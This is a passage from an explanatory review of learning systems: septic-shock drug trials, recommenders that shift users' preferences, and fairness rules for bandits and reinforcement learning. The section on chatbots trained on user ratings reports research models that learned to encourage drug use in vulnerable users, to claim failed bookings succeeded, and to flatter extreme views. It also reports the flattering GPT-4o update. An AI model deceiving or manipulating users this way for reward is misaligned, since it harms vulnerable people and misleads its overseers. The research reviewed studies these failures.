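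The trial was probably large enough to detect a substantial benefit. Peltan and colleagues calculated that 2,050 patients would give them an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 33% to 27.6%. With almost twice as many patients, they could probably have detected a fall of about four percentage points. If the odds ratio in OVISS applied to whole patients and not to hours of care, it would mean a fall of about 4.5 points from the same starting level. But the planners expected that about 30% of patients would never need enough of the other drugs to reach even the lower threshold, which would dilute any effect.

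VASSPR compared two fixed thresholds and did not test the learned rule, so a rule that takes account of each patient's condition could still be better than both. But OVISS recommended starting vasopressin earlier and in far more patients, and the trial is strong evidence against a large benefit from earlier use in general. *Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients*, an analysis that used observational data to imitate a trial, had also found a benefit from early use. Two studies of records can agree because they share the same bias, for example if more attentive doctors tend to start the drug early.

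HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reported that the OVISS researchers planned to use their model in clinical settings. Neither their rule nor the AI Clinician appears to have been tested in a published randomised trial. VASSPR offers a practical design for one. Its hospitals built the recommendations into their usual ordering software and took most of the data from routine records, so they could enrol every eligible patient. A similar group of hospitals could show doctors the learned rule's advice in some months and a simple threshold in others, and let them overrule both.

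## Does the system change the people it serves?

What a recommender shows people can change what they want to watch, whereas a patient with sepsis wants to survive whichever drug the doctors try first. A *preference shift* is a change in what a person wants caused by what the system shows or does. Some shifts are welcome, as when a music service gets somebody interested in jazz. The worry is that a system rewarded over time can sometimes get more reward by changing people's preferences than by serving the ones they already have, and that it may learn to do this without anyone intending it.

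### How changing an opinion can pay

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe the mechanism as a causal path:

recommendation → the user's opinions → later clicks → reward

Designers want a recommender system to earn its reward by a short path, in which a good recommendation gets a click. A longer path exists whenever what people read affects what they will click on next. The system's records contain clicks but no opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Even without a model of opinions, a system can exploit the longer path, because it only has to learn that some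 sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks than others.

Suppose a reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, and each right-wing article annoys the reader enough to multiply the left-wing click rate by 1.05. A system that maximizes only the chance of the next click always recommends left-wing articles and gets 12 clicks on average from 30 recommendations. A system that maximizes total clicks over all 30 can do better by starting with ten right-wing articles. Those ten get only one click on average, but they make the reader more partisan and raise the left-wing click rate to about 65%. The next 20 recommendations, all left-wing, then get about 13 clicks, which brings the total to 14.

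Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. They consider it "learnable" if the system can affect opinions and gain from doing so. A system "exploits" it only if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on opinions. Exploitation is much harder to establish on a real platform than learnability, because nobody can observe what the system would have learned without that effect.

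### Polarising simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Each user got 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user started with click rates of 40%, 10% and 10% for the three sources, and the centrist with 20%, 40% and 20%. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user saw an article from the opposing side, their click rate for their own side rose by a random factor, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999. Its only inputs were how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked on.

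With left-wing users, the system spent most of the first quarter of the session recommending centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, although these got few clicks. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles and collected the reward. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on users who had not been part of its training. The centrist user, whom the simulation did not allow to become polarised, got recommendations that matched their original tastes, which suggests that the strategy was not a quirk of training.

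But Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, based on research in which seeing a lot of content from the other side made people more partisan. They acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified. The result shows that a standard algorithm can find and use such an effect where one exists.

A crude alternative earned a similar reward by recommending ten articles at random and then staying with the source that had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because the system kept converging on tampering when it could have done about as well without it. A designer might find it reassuring, because a system could avoid tampering while giving up little reward.

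### Changing the audience

A system can also change who its users are. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by ending up with more predictable users. Inflammatory articles, for instance, may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away, which raises the system's accuracy even if nobody has changed their mind.

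Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service in which people became more interested in whatever topic the system put at the top, and used the service more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender was a small neural network that learned only to predict the next click. The researchers then added a technique that trains 20 copies of the recommender side by side and, every ten steps, replaces the worst copies with the best. Accuracy rose faster, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster too. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

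Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation so that some change was inevitable, but picking the most accurate copies increased it. No copy was trained to account for later clicks, but copies that happened to make their users more predictable scored better and were duplicated. A company that tries several versions of a recommender and keeps whichever gets the most engagement does something similar, even if no version is trained to account for later engagement.

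### Measuring and penalising the change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, want platforms to estimate preference shifts before they release a new policy. Engagement can't reveal these shifts, because a system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would still look successful as long as the person kept clicking. Carroll and colleagues therefore value each item a person chooses twice, once by the person's current preferences and once by preferences that they consider safe:

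shift = sum over time of (value under current preferences − value under safe preferences)

The result is large if people now like things that they would otherwise have disliked.

The comparison uses two versions of "safe" preferences. One is the preferences the person started with. The other is the *natural shift*, the preferences the person would have developed with a recommender that chose items at random. Ideally, the comparison would be with someone who could see everything on offer and choose freely, but there are no data on such people. A random feed at least removes the system's control over what the person sees.

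The penalty changes the reward so that the system has to maximise the value of the chosen items under the person's current, initial and natural preferences, weighted equally. An item therefore scores badly if it appeals only to preferences the system has created.

In the simulated test, users with certain preferences were more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. Users also tended to adopt preferences that they expected the service to satisfy. The reinforcement learning policy moved nearly all users to the same preferences, and a short-sighted policy did this to a lesser degree.

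| Value of the items users chose | Short-sighted | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Carroll and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning policy did 35% worse than the short-sighted one on totals that include current engagement, where reinforcement learning did better. The gap is wider on the shift measure alone. Compared with natural preferences, the shift was about 8.6 with reinforcement learning and 3.7 with the short-sighted policy.

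The penalty's success is less impressive than the totals suggest, because the penalised system was trained to maximise exactly that total. It also got 30% less current engagement than the unpenalised one. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that tracks tiny changes in watch time would probably disagree.

A platform can't look up its users' true preferences as researchers can in a simulation, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer preferences from what simulated users chose in 7,500 sessions. The model correctly ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the unpenalised policy's total at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33, so it missed much of the damage. The researchers chose the setting so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they say real settings may differ.

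### Removing the incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes calculating the reward so that the system gains nothing from changing a person in any way. This is meant to avoid having to say which changes are bad.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing earns nothing and the agent goes the long way. A recommender trained like this gets credit only for the clicks it would receive if users' preferences developed in some default way, for example as they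 would with random recommendations.

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in the simulated news service that Krueger's team had designed. Preferences drifted less than with ordinary training, and recommendations were almost as accurate. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing users the same topics.

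Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if people's preferences are unlikely to change for the worse as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust in this sense, but they also give a possible counterexample, in which the articles that interest someone most are also the ones that would radicalise them. A recommender that accurately matched articles to people's interests would then radicalise them even without an incentive to do so.

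The penalty can catch such side effects because it depends on the outcome. However, it also discourages good changes, such as a music service getting someone interested in jazz when a random feed would not have.

When a system acts over more than one step, experiments generally can't establish how much of a reward came from a change in preferences, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that a system relying on an old model of someone's preferences serves them badly when those preferences change for reasons unrelated to the system. For example, a person who became interested in politics after talking to friends would still get hardly any political articles.

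### No neutral baseline

Both remedies depend on how a person's preferences would have developed without the system, or at least under some acceptable alternative, and nobody agrees on what that alternative should be. A random feed also influences people, and its influence depends on what gets uploaded. If content farms produce half the videos, half of a random feed will come from them. Someone without the app might watch television instead, which also affects what people want. A person's preferences can also get worse without a recommender.

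Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that mathematics alone cannot settle whether a system should change what people want. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. His total is positive after three exposures, so a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings will convert him. Bob would never have wanted this before his conversion, but would always want it afterwards.

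Most people would side with the original Bob. But the same numbers could describe someone who hates their first weeks of exercise and later loves it, and many people would then side with the later self. We judge the two cases differently because of what we think of conspiracy theories and exercise, which the model doesn't include.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences a system should satisfy:

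| Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person's at the start | Can lock people into old views |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to change for the better |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
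| The person's at the next step only | Can still reward influence, and limits what the system can achieve |
| Those the designers consider right | Somebody has to decide what is right |
| All those the person could come to have, none of which may be worse served than without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

A system can harm a person even by serving their original wishes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

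They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Some baselines may be better than others even if there is no agreement on which to use, and a platform could check whether a policy looks harmful under several of them.

Another option is to ask people what they would like to want. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that remedies must consider these preferences about preferences to respect people's autonomy. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, but notes that a platform may have a financial interest in ignoring the answer. The system may also have influenced the answer, since the converted Bob would presumably say he is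 glad to have learned the truth.

### Short horizons

The simplest precaution is to reward a system only for the immediate response, or at least only for responses in the near future. YouTube's system, for instance, added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours. A short horizon rules out any strategy that takes longer to work, and it removes the benefit of some others, such as converting Bob, which increases the reward only from the third exposure.

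A system with a short horizon can still influence people, as the short-sighted policy in the 2022 simulation shows. A short horizon can even encourage harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks now but makes people lose trust in the recommendations. A system that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, whereas one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

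Making a learning system short-sighted is also surprisingly hard. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an action called "defect" earns half a point more than "cooperate" now but loses a full point in the next round. A learner with a discount factor of zero considers only the immediate reward, so it should always defect. In three out of five runs, a Q-learning system cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. This was probably because its policy changed slowly, so when it cooperated, it had usually also cooperated in the round before and was collecting the benefit. That made cooperating look better than it was. Cooperating does no harm in this game, but a recommender could learn to favor slow-acting influence on its users in the same way.

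### What feeds do to real people

There is good evidence that feeds influence people. Carroll and colleagues (2022) cite studies in which changes in content affected people's behaviour, moods, beliefs and preferences. Two later field experiments took place on X, formerly Twitter.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Users who saw fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party came to feel about two points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more came to feel about two points colder. These changes are small, but the experiment was short.

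Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to a chronological feed or to X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues, including the war in Ukraine. Their party identification and their hostility towards the other party did not change significantly. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following conservative activists they had found through the algorithm. So turning off a recommender does not necessarily undo its effects on people.

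Neither experiment shows a system learning to manipulate people. In the first, the researchers decided how to reorder the posts. In the second, X's algorithm changed opinions, but it may just have promoted posts that got a response. Nothing indicates that it had learned to make people more conservative because conservative users would click more later. The European Commission's concerns about TikTok, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes them, are about compulsive use rather than learned manipulation.

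A direct test would compare two recommenders that differ only in whether their reward includes later behaviour, and measure what their users want. Pinterest's live test of RecoMind came close to this design, but the published results do not cover whether users' tastes changed. Outsiders can't easily run such a test because almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders secret.

### Chatbots trained on ratings

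A chatbot can learn from its users' ratings much as a recommender learns from clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases at the start. After a few rounds, they had learned harmful ways to get good ratings:

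- When users said they were tempted to take drugs or steal, the chatbot encouraged them.
- When its booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks, and more of them went ahead.
- When users asked about politics, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

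Only the third case clearly involves changing what someone decides to do. In the others, the chatbot mostly took advantage of wishes, opinions or ignorance that people already had.

Williams and colleagues then made the first case more realistic. Only 2% of users now gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. These conversations lasted only one turn, so the targeting does not require long-term planning. With horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the models did not get noticeably worse.

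Such behaviour is hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with them. The chatbot trained with that share of vulnerable users also scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The remedies helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety data improved scores on the standard tests but otherwise did little, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to steer people away from booking.

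All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote the rules by which they rewarded bad answers. The researchers admit that the set-up for harmful decisions is unrealistic. Their best reply is the 2% result, since it would apply even if only a few real people rewarded chatbots for bad answers. They also cite a study with real evaluators, in which training on human feedback made language models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

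### The flattering GPT-4o update

The closest thing to a real-world case involved ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

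One of the changes was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had felt the model was slightly "off", but users liked it in live comparisons and OpenAI released it. Those comparisons should have caught the problem, but they relied on users' approval, much like the ratings that had probably helped to cause it.

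The OpenAI case shows that ratings from real users can contribute to harmful behaviour in a widely used product, which makes the simulations more credible. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once. There is no public evidence that the model singled out vulnerable people, as the simulated chatbots did, or that it changed what its users wanted.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could well reduce flattery if people get tired of it or come to regret the advice that came with it. But a system trained on how satisfied people are after weeks of conversation can also get more reward by changing what satisfies them.

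## What does it mean for a learning system to be fair?

A system that doesn't change people's preferences can still treat some people worse than others. What counts as unfair depends on people's role in the decision. When a lender picks one of several loan applicants, the applicants are the *options*, and each of them wants the loan. When a clinic picks a reminder for a patient, the patient is the *recipient* and wants whichever reminder works. *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes fairness to the options from fairness to the users, who are the recipients. A music service needs both kinds of fairness, because musicians are its options and listeners are its recipients. In SAHELI, a system that picks which Indian mothers to phone, the mothers have both roles, since the system chooses among them and the calls are for their benefit.

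Fairness rules also differ in whom they compare. *Individual fairness* requires similar treatment for people who are alike or equally deserving. *Group fairness* requires some measure of treatment or outcome to be about equal across groups. In *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) call fairness an essentially contested idea and relate disputes over its definition to different theories of what fairness is.

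### Never favouring a worse candidate

Research on fair bandits began with a rule for people as options. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, require that a worse applicant never have a better chance than a better one, even while the system is still learning who is better. For every pair of options i and j, at every decision,

πᵢ > πⱼ only if μᵢ > μⱼ

Here π is the probability that the system selects an option, and μ is the option's true expected reward, such as the probability that the applicant repays a loan. The rule must hold throughout learning with probability at least 1 − δ.

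Under this requirement, a lender that knew every μ could always pick the best applicant, but a lender that is still learning can favour one applicant over another only when the data practically rule out that the other is at least as good. Suppose a lender divides applicants into three groups, and its confidence intervals for their repayment rates are 70–80% for group A, 62–72% for group B and 54–64% for group C. The intervals for A and B overlap, so A and B must have equal chances of getting a loan, and the same is true of B and C. All three groups therefore get the same chance, although the lender can be confident that A repays at a higher rate than C.

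The algorithm that Joseph and colleagues propose gives equal chances to every group connected by such a chain of overlaps to the group with the highest upper limit. It permanently drops any group that loses this connection.

The usual exploration methods break the rule. If one option has succeeded three times in ten and another five times in ten, Thompson sampling picks the first 19% of the time, but the rule would still require an even split. Upper-confidence-bound methods are designed to favour options with little data, even though those options may be worse.

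Giving groups equal chances adds a lot of regret when there are many groups. With k groups and T decisions, the algorithm's regret is about √(k³T), apart from a slowly growing factor, compared with about √(kT) for the best methods without the rule. With ten groups, that is about ten times as much regret. Joseph and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that obeys the rule can do much better in the worst case, a long chain of groups that each differ only slightly from the next.

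For example, suppose the repayment rates of ten groups are evenly spaced from 35% to 65%. The lender needs about 43 loans per group for ordinary 95% confidence intervals to separate the best group from the worst. To separate neighbouring groups, whose rates differ by 3.3 percentage points, it needs roughly 3,500 per group, or 35,000 in total. While the lender gives all ten groups equal chances of a loan, half the borrowers repay, compared with 65% in the best group.

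Learning under the rule can take many more decisions when the lender uses facts about each applicant. The number stays manageable if the expected reward is a weighted sum of those facts. But if only applicants who meet every condition on some unknown list repay, for instance having a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default, the number of decisions needed to learn the list can grow exponentially with the number of facts.

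### How much protection does the rule give?

The protection is also limited because μ usually measures what the decision-maker wants. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the reward is the benefit to the company, such a rule may not be fair from the applicant's point of view. If the reward is a manager's performance ratings, and the manager rates women lower for the same work, the rule allows the system to favour men.

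Breaking the rule can help groups that employers have overlooked. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 88,666 applications to a large American company, in which an upper-confidence-bound method chose whom to interview. The method more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected. It also improved the quality of the selection, measured by the chance that the company would hire those selected. A system that only predicted success selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The study used existing records, so it does not show what would have happened if the system had actually chosen the interviewees. Still, it gives reason to doubt that favouring people about whom little is known is always unfair to those who have historically lost out.

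Giving people equal chances under uncertainty is easier to defend if it is seen as a lottery. If an employer can't tell which of two people is better, a coin toss at least gives neither of them a reason to complain about bias. Who should bear the burden of the system's learning is a separate question.

### When a choice changes later choices

Hiring someone today can change who applies next year. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) therefore extends the rule to Markov decision processes by comparing actions on long-term reward. The system may choose one action with higher probability than another only if the first has a higher expected discounted reward, assuming the system acts optimally afterwards.

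They show that this can make learning impractically slow, using a corridor of states as an example. "Right" moves one step forward and "left" goes back to the start. Every state gives the same known reward except the last, which may give more. Until the system has reached the last state, it can't determine whether "right" is better than "left", so the rule requires it to choose by tossing a fair coin. With 20 states, it needs 19 heads in a row to get there, which takes about a million tosses on average. A system without the rule could go right 19 times.

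Even if slightly unequal probabilities are allowed, the required time still grows exponentially with the number of states. Jabbari and colleagues get a better result by relaxing the comparison of rewards instead. Under *approximate-action fairness*, the system may favour a worse action as long as its long-term reward is lower by no more than a chosen margin. Far from the end of the corridor, discounting shrinks the possible extra reward to within this margin, so the system may favour going right.

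The required time then grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, rather than with the number of states. With two actions, the exponential term is about 2¹⁰, or 1,000, when γ is 0.9, and about 2¹⁰⁰ when γ is 0.99. Jabbari and colleagues prove that this kind of growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Real hiring problems may be much easier than the corridor, but an employer that cares about long-term effects can't assume that they are.

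### Chances that match merit

An employer that is forbidden to favour worse candidates still has a lot of freedom. It may give every job to a group that is better by a tiny margin. It may also favour group A whenever A is better and toss a coin whenever B is better, which Jabbari and colleagues call "conditional discrimination".

*Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (Liu, Radanovic and colleagues, 2017) proposes a stricter standard, *calibrated fairness*, under which the system must choose each option with the same probability that the option will turn out to be the best. In the paper's example, one option always earns 1, and the other earns 2 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average (1 compared with 0.8), so the rule of Joseph and colleagues allows the system to choose it every time. Calibrated fairness requires a 60/40 split, because the second option does better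 40% of the time, and this lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.92.

This resembles Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that its *average* is the highest. But that probability approaches 0 or 1 as data accumulate, while the 60/40 split stays the same. Liu and colleagues therefore add a step to Thompson sampling. After drawing a plausible success rate for each option, their algorithm also draws a success or failure at that rate and picks the option with the better result.

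If the options are groups of applicants, calibrated fairness gives the weaker group a real chance of selection because its members' results vary. This justification is less convincing when the employer has good information about the individual. An excellent applicant from a group with varied results should not have to depend on a lottery. Liu and colleagues leave the use of individual information to later work.

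### Sharing out attention

A job site usually shows employers a ranked list, and few people read to the bottom. Research on *fairness of exposure* therefore treats attention as a limited resource, as *Fair ranking* (2022) explains. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine three men whom 80%, 79% and 78% of employers would find relevant, and three women with 77%, 76% and 75%. Ranking by relevance puts all the men first. If the attention at position j is proportional to 1/log(1 + j), a common assumption, the women get about 45% less exposure on average, even though their average relevance is only 3 points lower. (Singh and Joachims say 30%, apparently the difference in points on a scale where the top position counts as 1.)

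One remedy is to show different employers different orders, with probabilities chosen so that each person's exposure is proportional to their relevance. In this example, the women would then get about 4% less exposure than the men and, by the same formula, the list would be only about 0.7% less useful to employers.

Wang and colleagues apply the idea to bandits, which otherwise tend to end up showing only the most popular item. Each option's probability is

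π(a) = f(μₐ) / Σ f(μ)

where the designer chooses the *merit function* f, and the sum covers all options. If two songs get clicks from 10% and 9% of listeners and merit is simply the click rate, they get 53% and 47% of the exposure. If merit is the click rate to the tenth power, they get 74% and 26%. Both splits count as proportional to merit, so the choice of f matters as much as the rule. Wang and colleagues prove that the total deviation from the fair split grows only about as fast as √(KT), for K options and T decisions, provided that every option has some minimum merit and f is not too steep.

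Proportional shares are not always possible. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) describes a limit on them when a system chooses several people at once, as SAHELI does. If a system picks two of three people with merits of 8, 1 and 1, the first person's proportional share would be a 160% chance of being picked. *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (2024) combines a guaranteed minimum share for each group with shares based on merit within the group, and reports little loss of reward in simulations.

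Defining merit is the harder problem. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) notes that researchers refer to an item's worthiness without defining it, and often use relevance instead. Singh and Joachims admit that the women's 3-point disadvantage in relevance might come from 3% of employers being biased against women. Neither ranking by relevance nor making exposure proportional to it would remove that bias, but proportional exposure would keep it small, whereas ranking by relevance turns it into a 45% loss of exposure.

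### When people receive the choice

The clinic chooses among reminders rather than among patients, so fairness rules for recipients compare how well people fare. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are younger and half older, and the clinic can choose among four policies. The table shows how many more patients per 100 in each group turn up under each policy than without any reminder.

| Policy | Younger | Older | Sum | Product | Which rule chooses it |
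|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 | 54 | 200 | Highest total |
| B | 30 | 12 | 42 | 360 | Highest Nash product |
| C | 18 | 15 | 33 | 270 | Best for the worst-off group |
| D | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 | Equal expected reward |

An ordinary reinforcement learning system maximises the total and chooses A. *Equal expected reward* requires the same average result in both groups, which only D provides. *Maximin*, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, makes the worst-off group's result as high as possible and chooses C. The *Nash product* multiplies the groups' gains, so it responds to percentage changes. Moving from A to B reduces younger people's gain by 40% but triples older people's, so the product rises.

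Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a formula that connects three of these rules. The system maximises the sum over groups of

x^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

where x is a group's gain, and ln x replaces the expression when α is 1. In the example, α = 0 chooses A, α = 1 chooses B and α = 3 chooses C. As α grows without limit, the formula approaches maximin. No value of α chooses D, because B and C are both better for both groups.

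The Nash product also depends on the starting point. Suppose the clinic's present reminder already brings in 10 extra older people per 100 and no extra younger ones. Relative to that reminder, B gains 30 older and 2 younger people, a product of 60, while C gains 18 and 5, a product of 90, so C is now the choice under this rule. Maximin doesn't need a starting point in this sense, but it depends only on how the worst-off group does. It would rule out a policy that helped younger people enormously if that policy brought in one fewer older person.

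A learning system can only estimate how well off each group is. A small group may look worst off just because a few of its members were unlucky, and a system that follows maximin would then redirect its efforts to that group for no good reason.

### Group and individual fairness in simulation

Cimpean and colleagues' framework, FAReL, treats the reward and each fairness measure as separate goals. It learns many policies with different trade-offs, so the people responsible can choose among them instead of settling on one rule in advance.

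The tests simulated hiring and fraud detection. In the hiring test, the system built a team of 100 from up to 1,000 applicants, whose characteristics followed Belgian population statistics. In the fraud test, it decided which credit card payments to check, and group fairness meant similar treatment of payments from two continents. One measure of group fairness, *statistical parity*, compares how often each group gets a given decision. Another, *equal opportunity*, compares how often qualified people in each group get hired. One measure of individual fairness compared the probabilities the system assigned to the two people in every pair, and another compared each person's decision with those for the five most similar people.

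When the hiring system maximised reward alone, it scored close to the maximum on every group measure but lower on individual fairness. Training it for statistical parity also left individual fairness low. This can happen because a company can hire equal shares of men and women while treating two equally qualified women very differently. Policies trained for one of the two individual fairness measures did badly on the other.

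In fraud detection, the group fairness measures agreed less with one another. Changing the formula for measuring similarity could also make the same policy look much more or less fair to individuals.

The evidence that group and individual fairness diverge is mixed. Cimpean and colleagues suggest that the two were mostly aligned in some of the hiring tests. They also found that a system could score well on fairness even when its reward was biased. When they made 70% of applicants men and added a bonus for hiring men to the reward, the system scored almost perfectly on the measure that compares similar people.

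Another advantage of the simulation over real life was that it contained the correct decision for every applicant. A real employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so it can't calculate equal opportunity from its records without further assumptions. Partial feedback limits how well fairness can be measured, as well as how well the system can learn.

### Can a fairness rule make everyone worse off?

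Policy D in the clinic example is perfectly equal, but policy B would help both younger and older people more. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, object that this can happen when designers impose a rule without looking at its effects. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that common definitions of fairness based on cause and effect can lead decision-makers, such as a college that wants its students to be both well prepared and diverse, to policies that serve their own goals worse than another policy would. The paper also notes that criminal risk scores that ignore gender overestimate the risk that women will reoffend, so a rule meant to prevent discrimination may keep more women in jail.

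Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose stating how much equality is worth and then maximising the total value. They illustrate this with free rides to court in Santa Clara County, California, using records of 22,283 public defender cases. A policy that buys the most court appearances per dollar favours people who live near the courthouse, because their rides are cheaper. Vietnamese clients tend to live further away, so with a budget of $80,000, the policy would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues subtract a penalty for unequal spending from the policy's value, so that officials can decide how many missed court dates they would accept for a smaller gap. These results come from a simulation that assumed everyone offered a ride would appear in court.

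Their approach makes the trade-off visible, but it can still lead to the outcome they object to. If the clinic maximised the sum of the two groups' gains minus a penalty on the gap between them, it would choose D once the penalty exceeded about 4.3 per point. The penalty can also target the wrong gap. If it equalised spending, for example, Vietnamese clients would still get fewer rides per person because their rides cost more.

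One reply is that the objection applies only to some fairness rules. Maximin and the Nash product never choose a policy if another is better for every group. When people compete for a fixed number of jobs, a fairness rule mostly changes who gets them, so it can't make all the applicants worse off. Loans are different, because a borrower who can't repay may be worse off than someone the lender turned down.

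Defenders of fairness rules can also reply that outcomes are not all that matters. A lender that rejects someone because of their race wrongs that person even if total repayments rise. On this view, a fairness rule resembles a limit on what may be done to people, and it isn't refuted just because it worsens some outcomes. This argument is persuasive for rules against mistreating individuals but much less so for choosing D, since it is hard to name anyone whom B would wrong.

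Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, argue for a consequentialist approach but acknowledge its weaknesses. They criticise the usual fairness measures for counting only immediate effects on the people directly subject to the decision, which leaves open whether the rules help over years. But they also say that no way of valuing outcomes is universally acceptable and that choosing one is a political act. Adding up everyone's well-being, for instance, does not distinguish an equal society from a very unequal one with the same total.

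Consequentialists also have a reason to favour fixed rules, because people are bad at predicting the effects of each decision. An official who is free to weigh every consideration can justify almost any result by adjusting the weights, whereas an outsider can check whether two groups got loans at the same rate. It therefore makes sense to keep a simple fairness measure even where the policy maximises something broader, and to require an explanation when the measure gets worse.

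## Who pays for exploration, and who gains from it?

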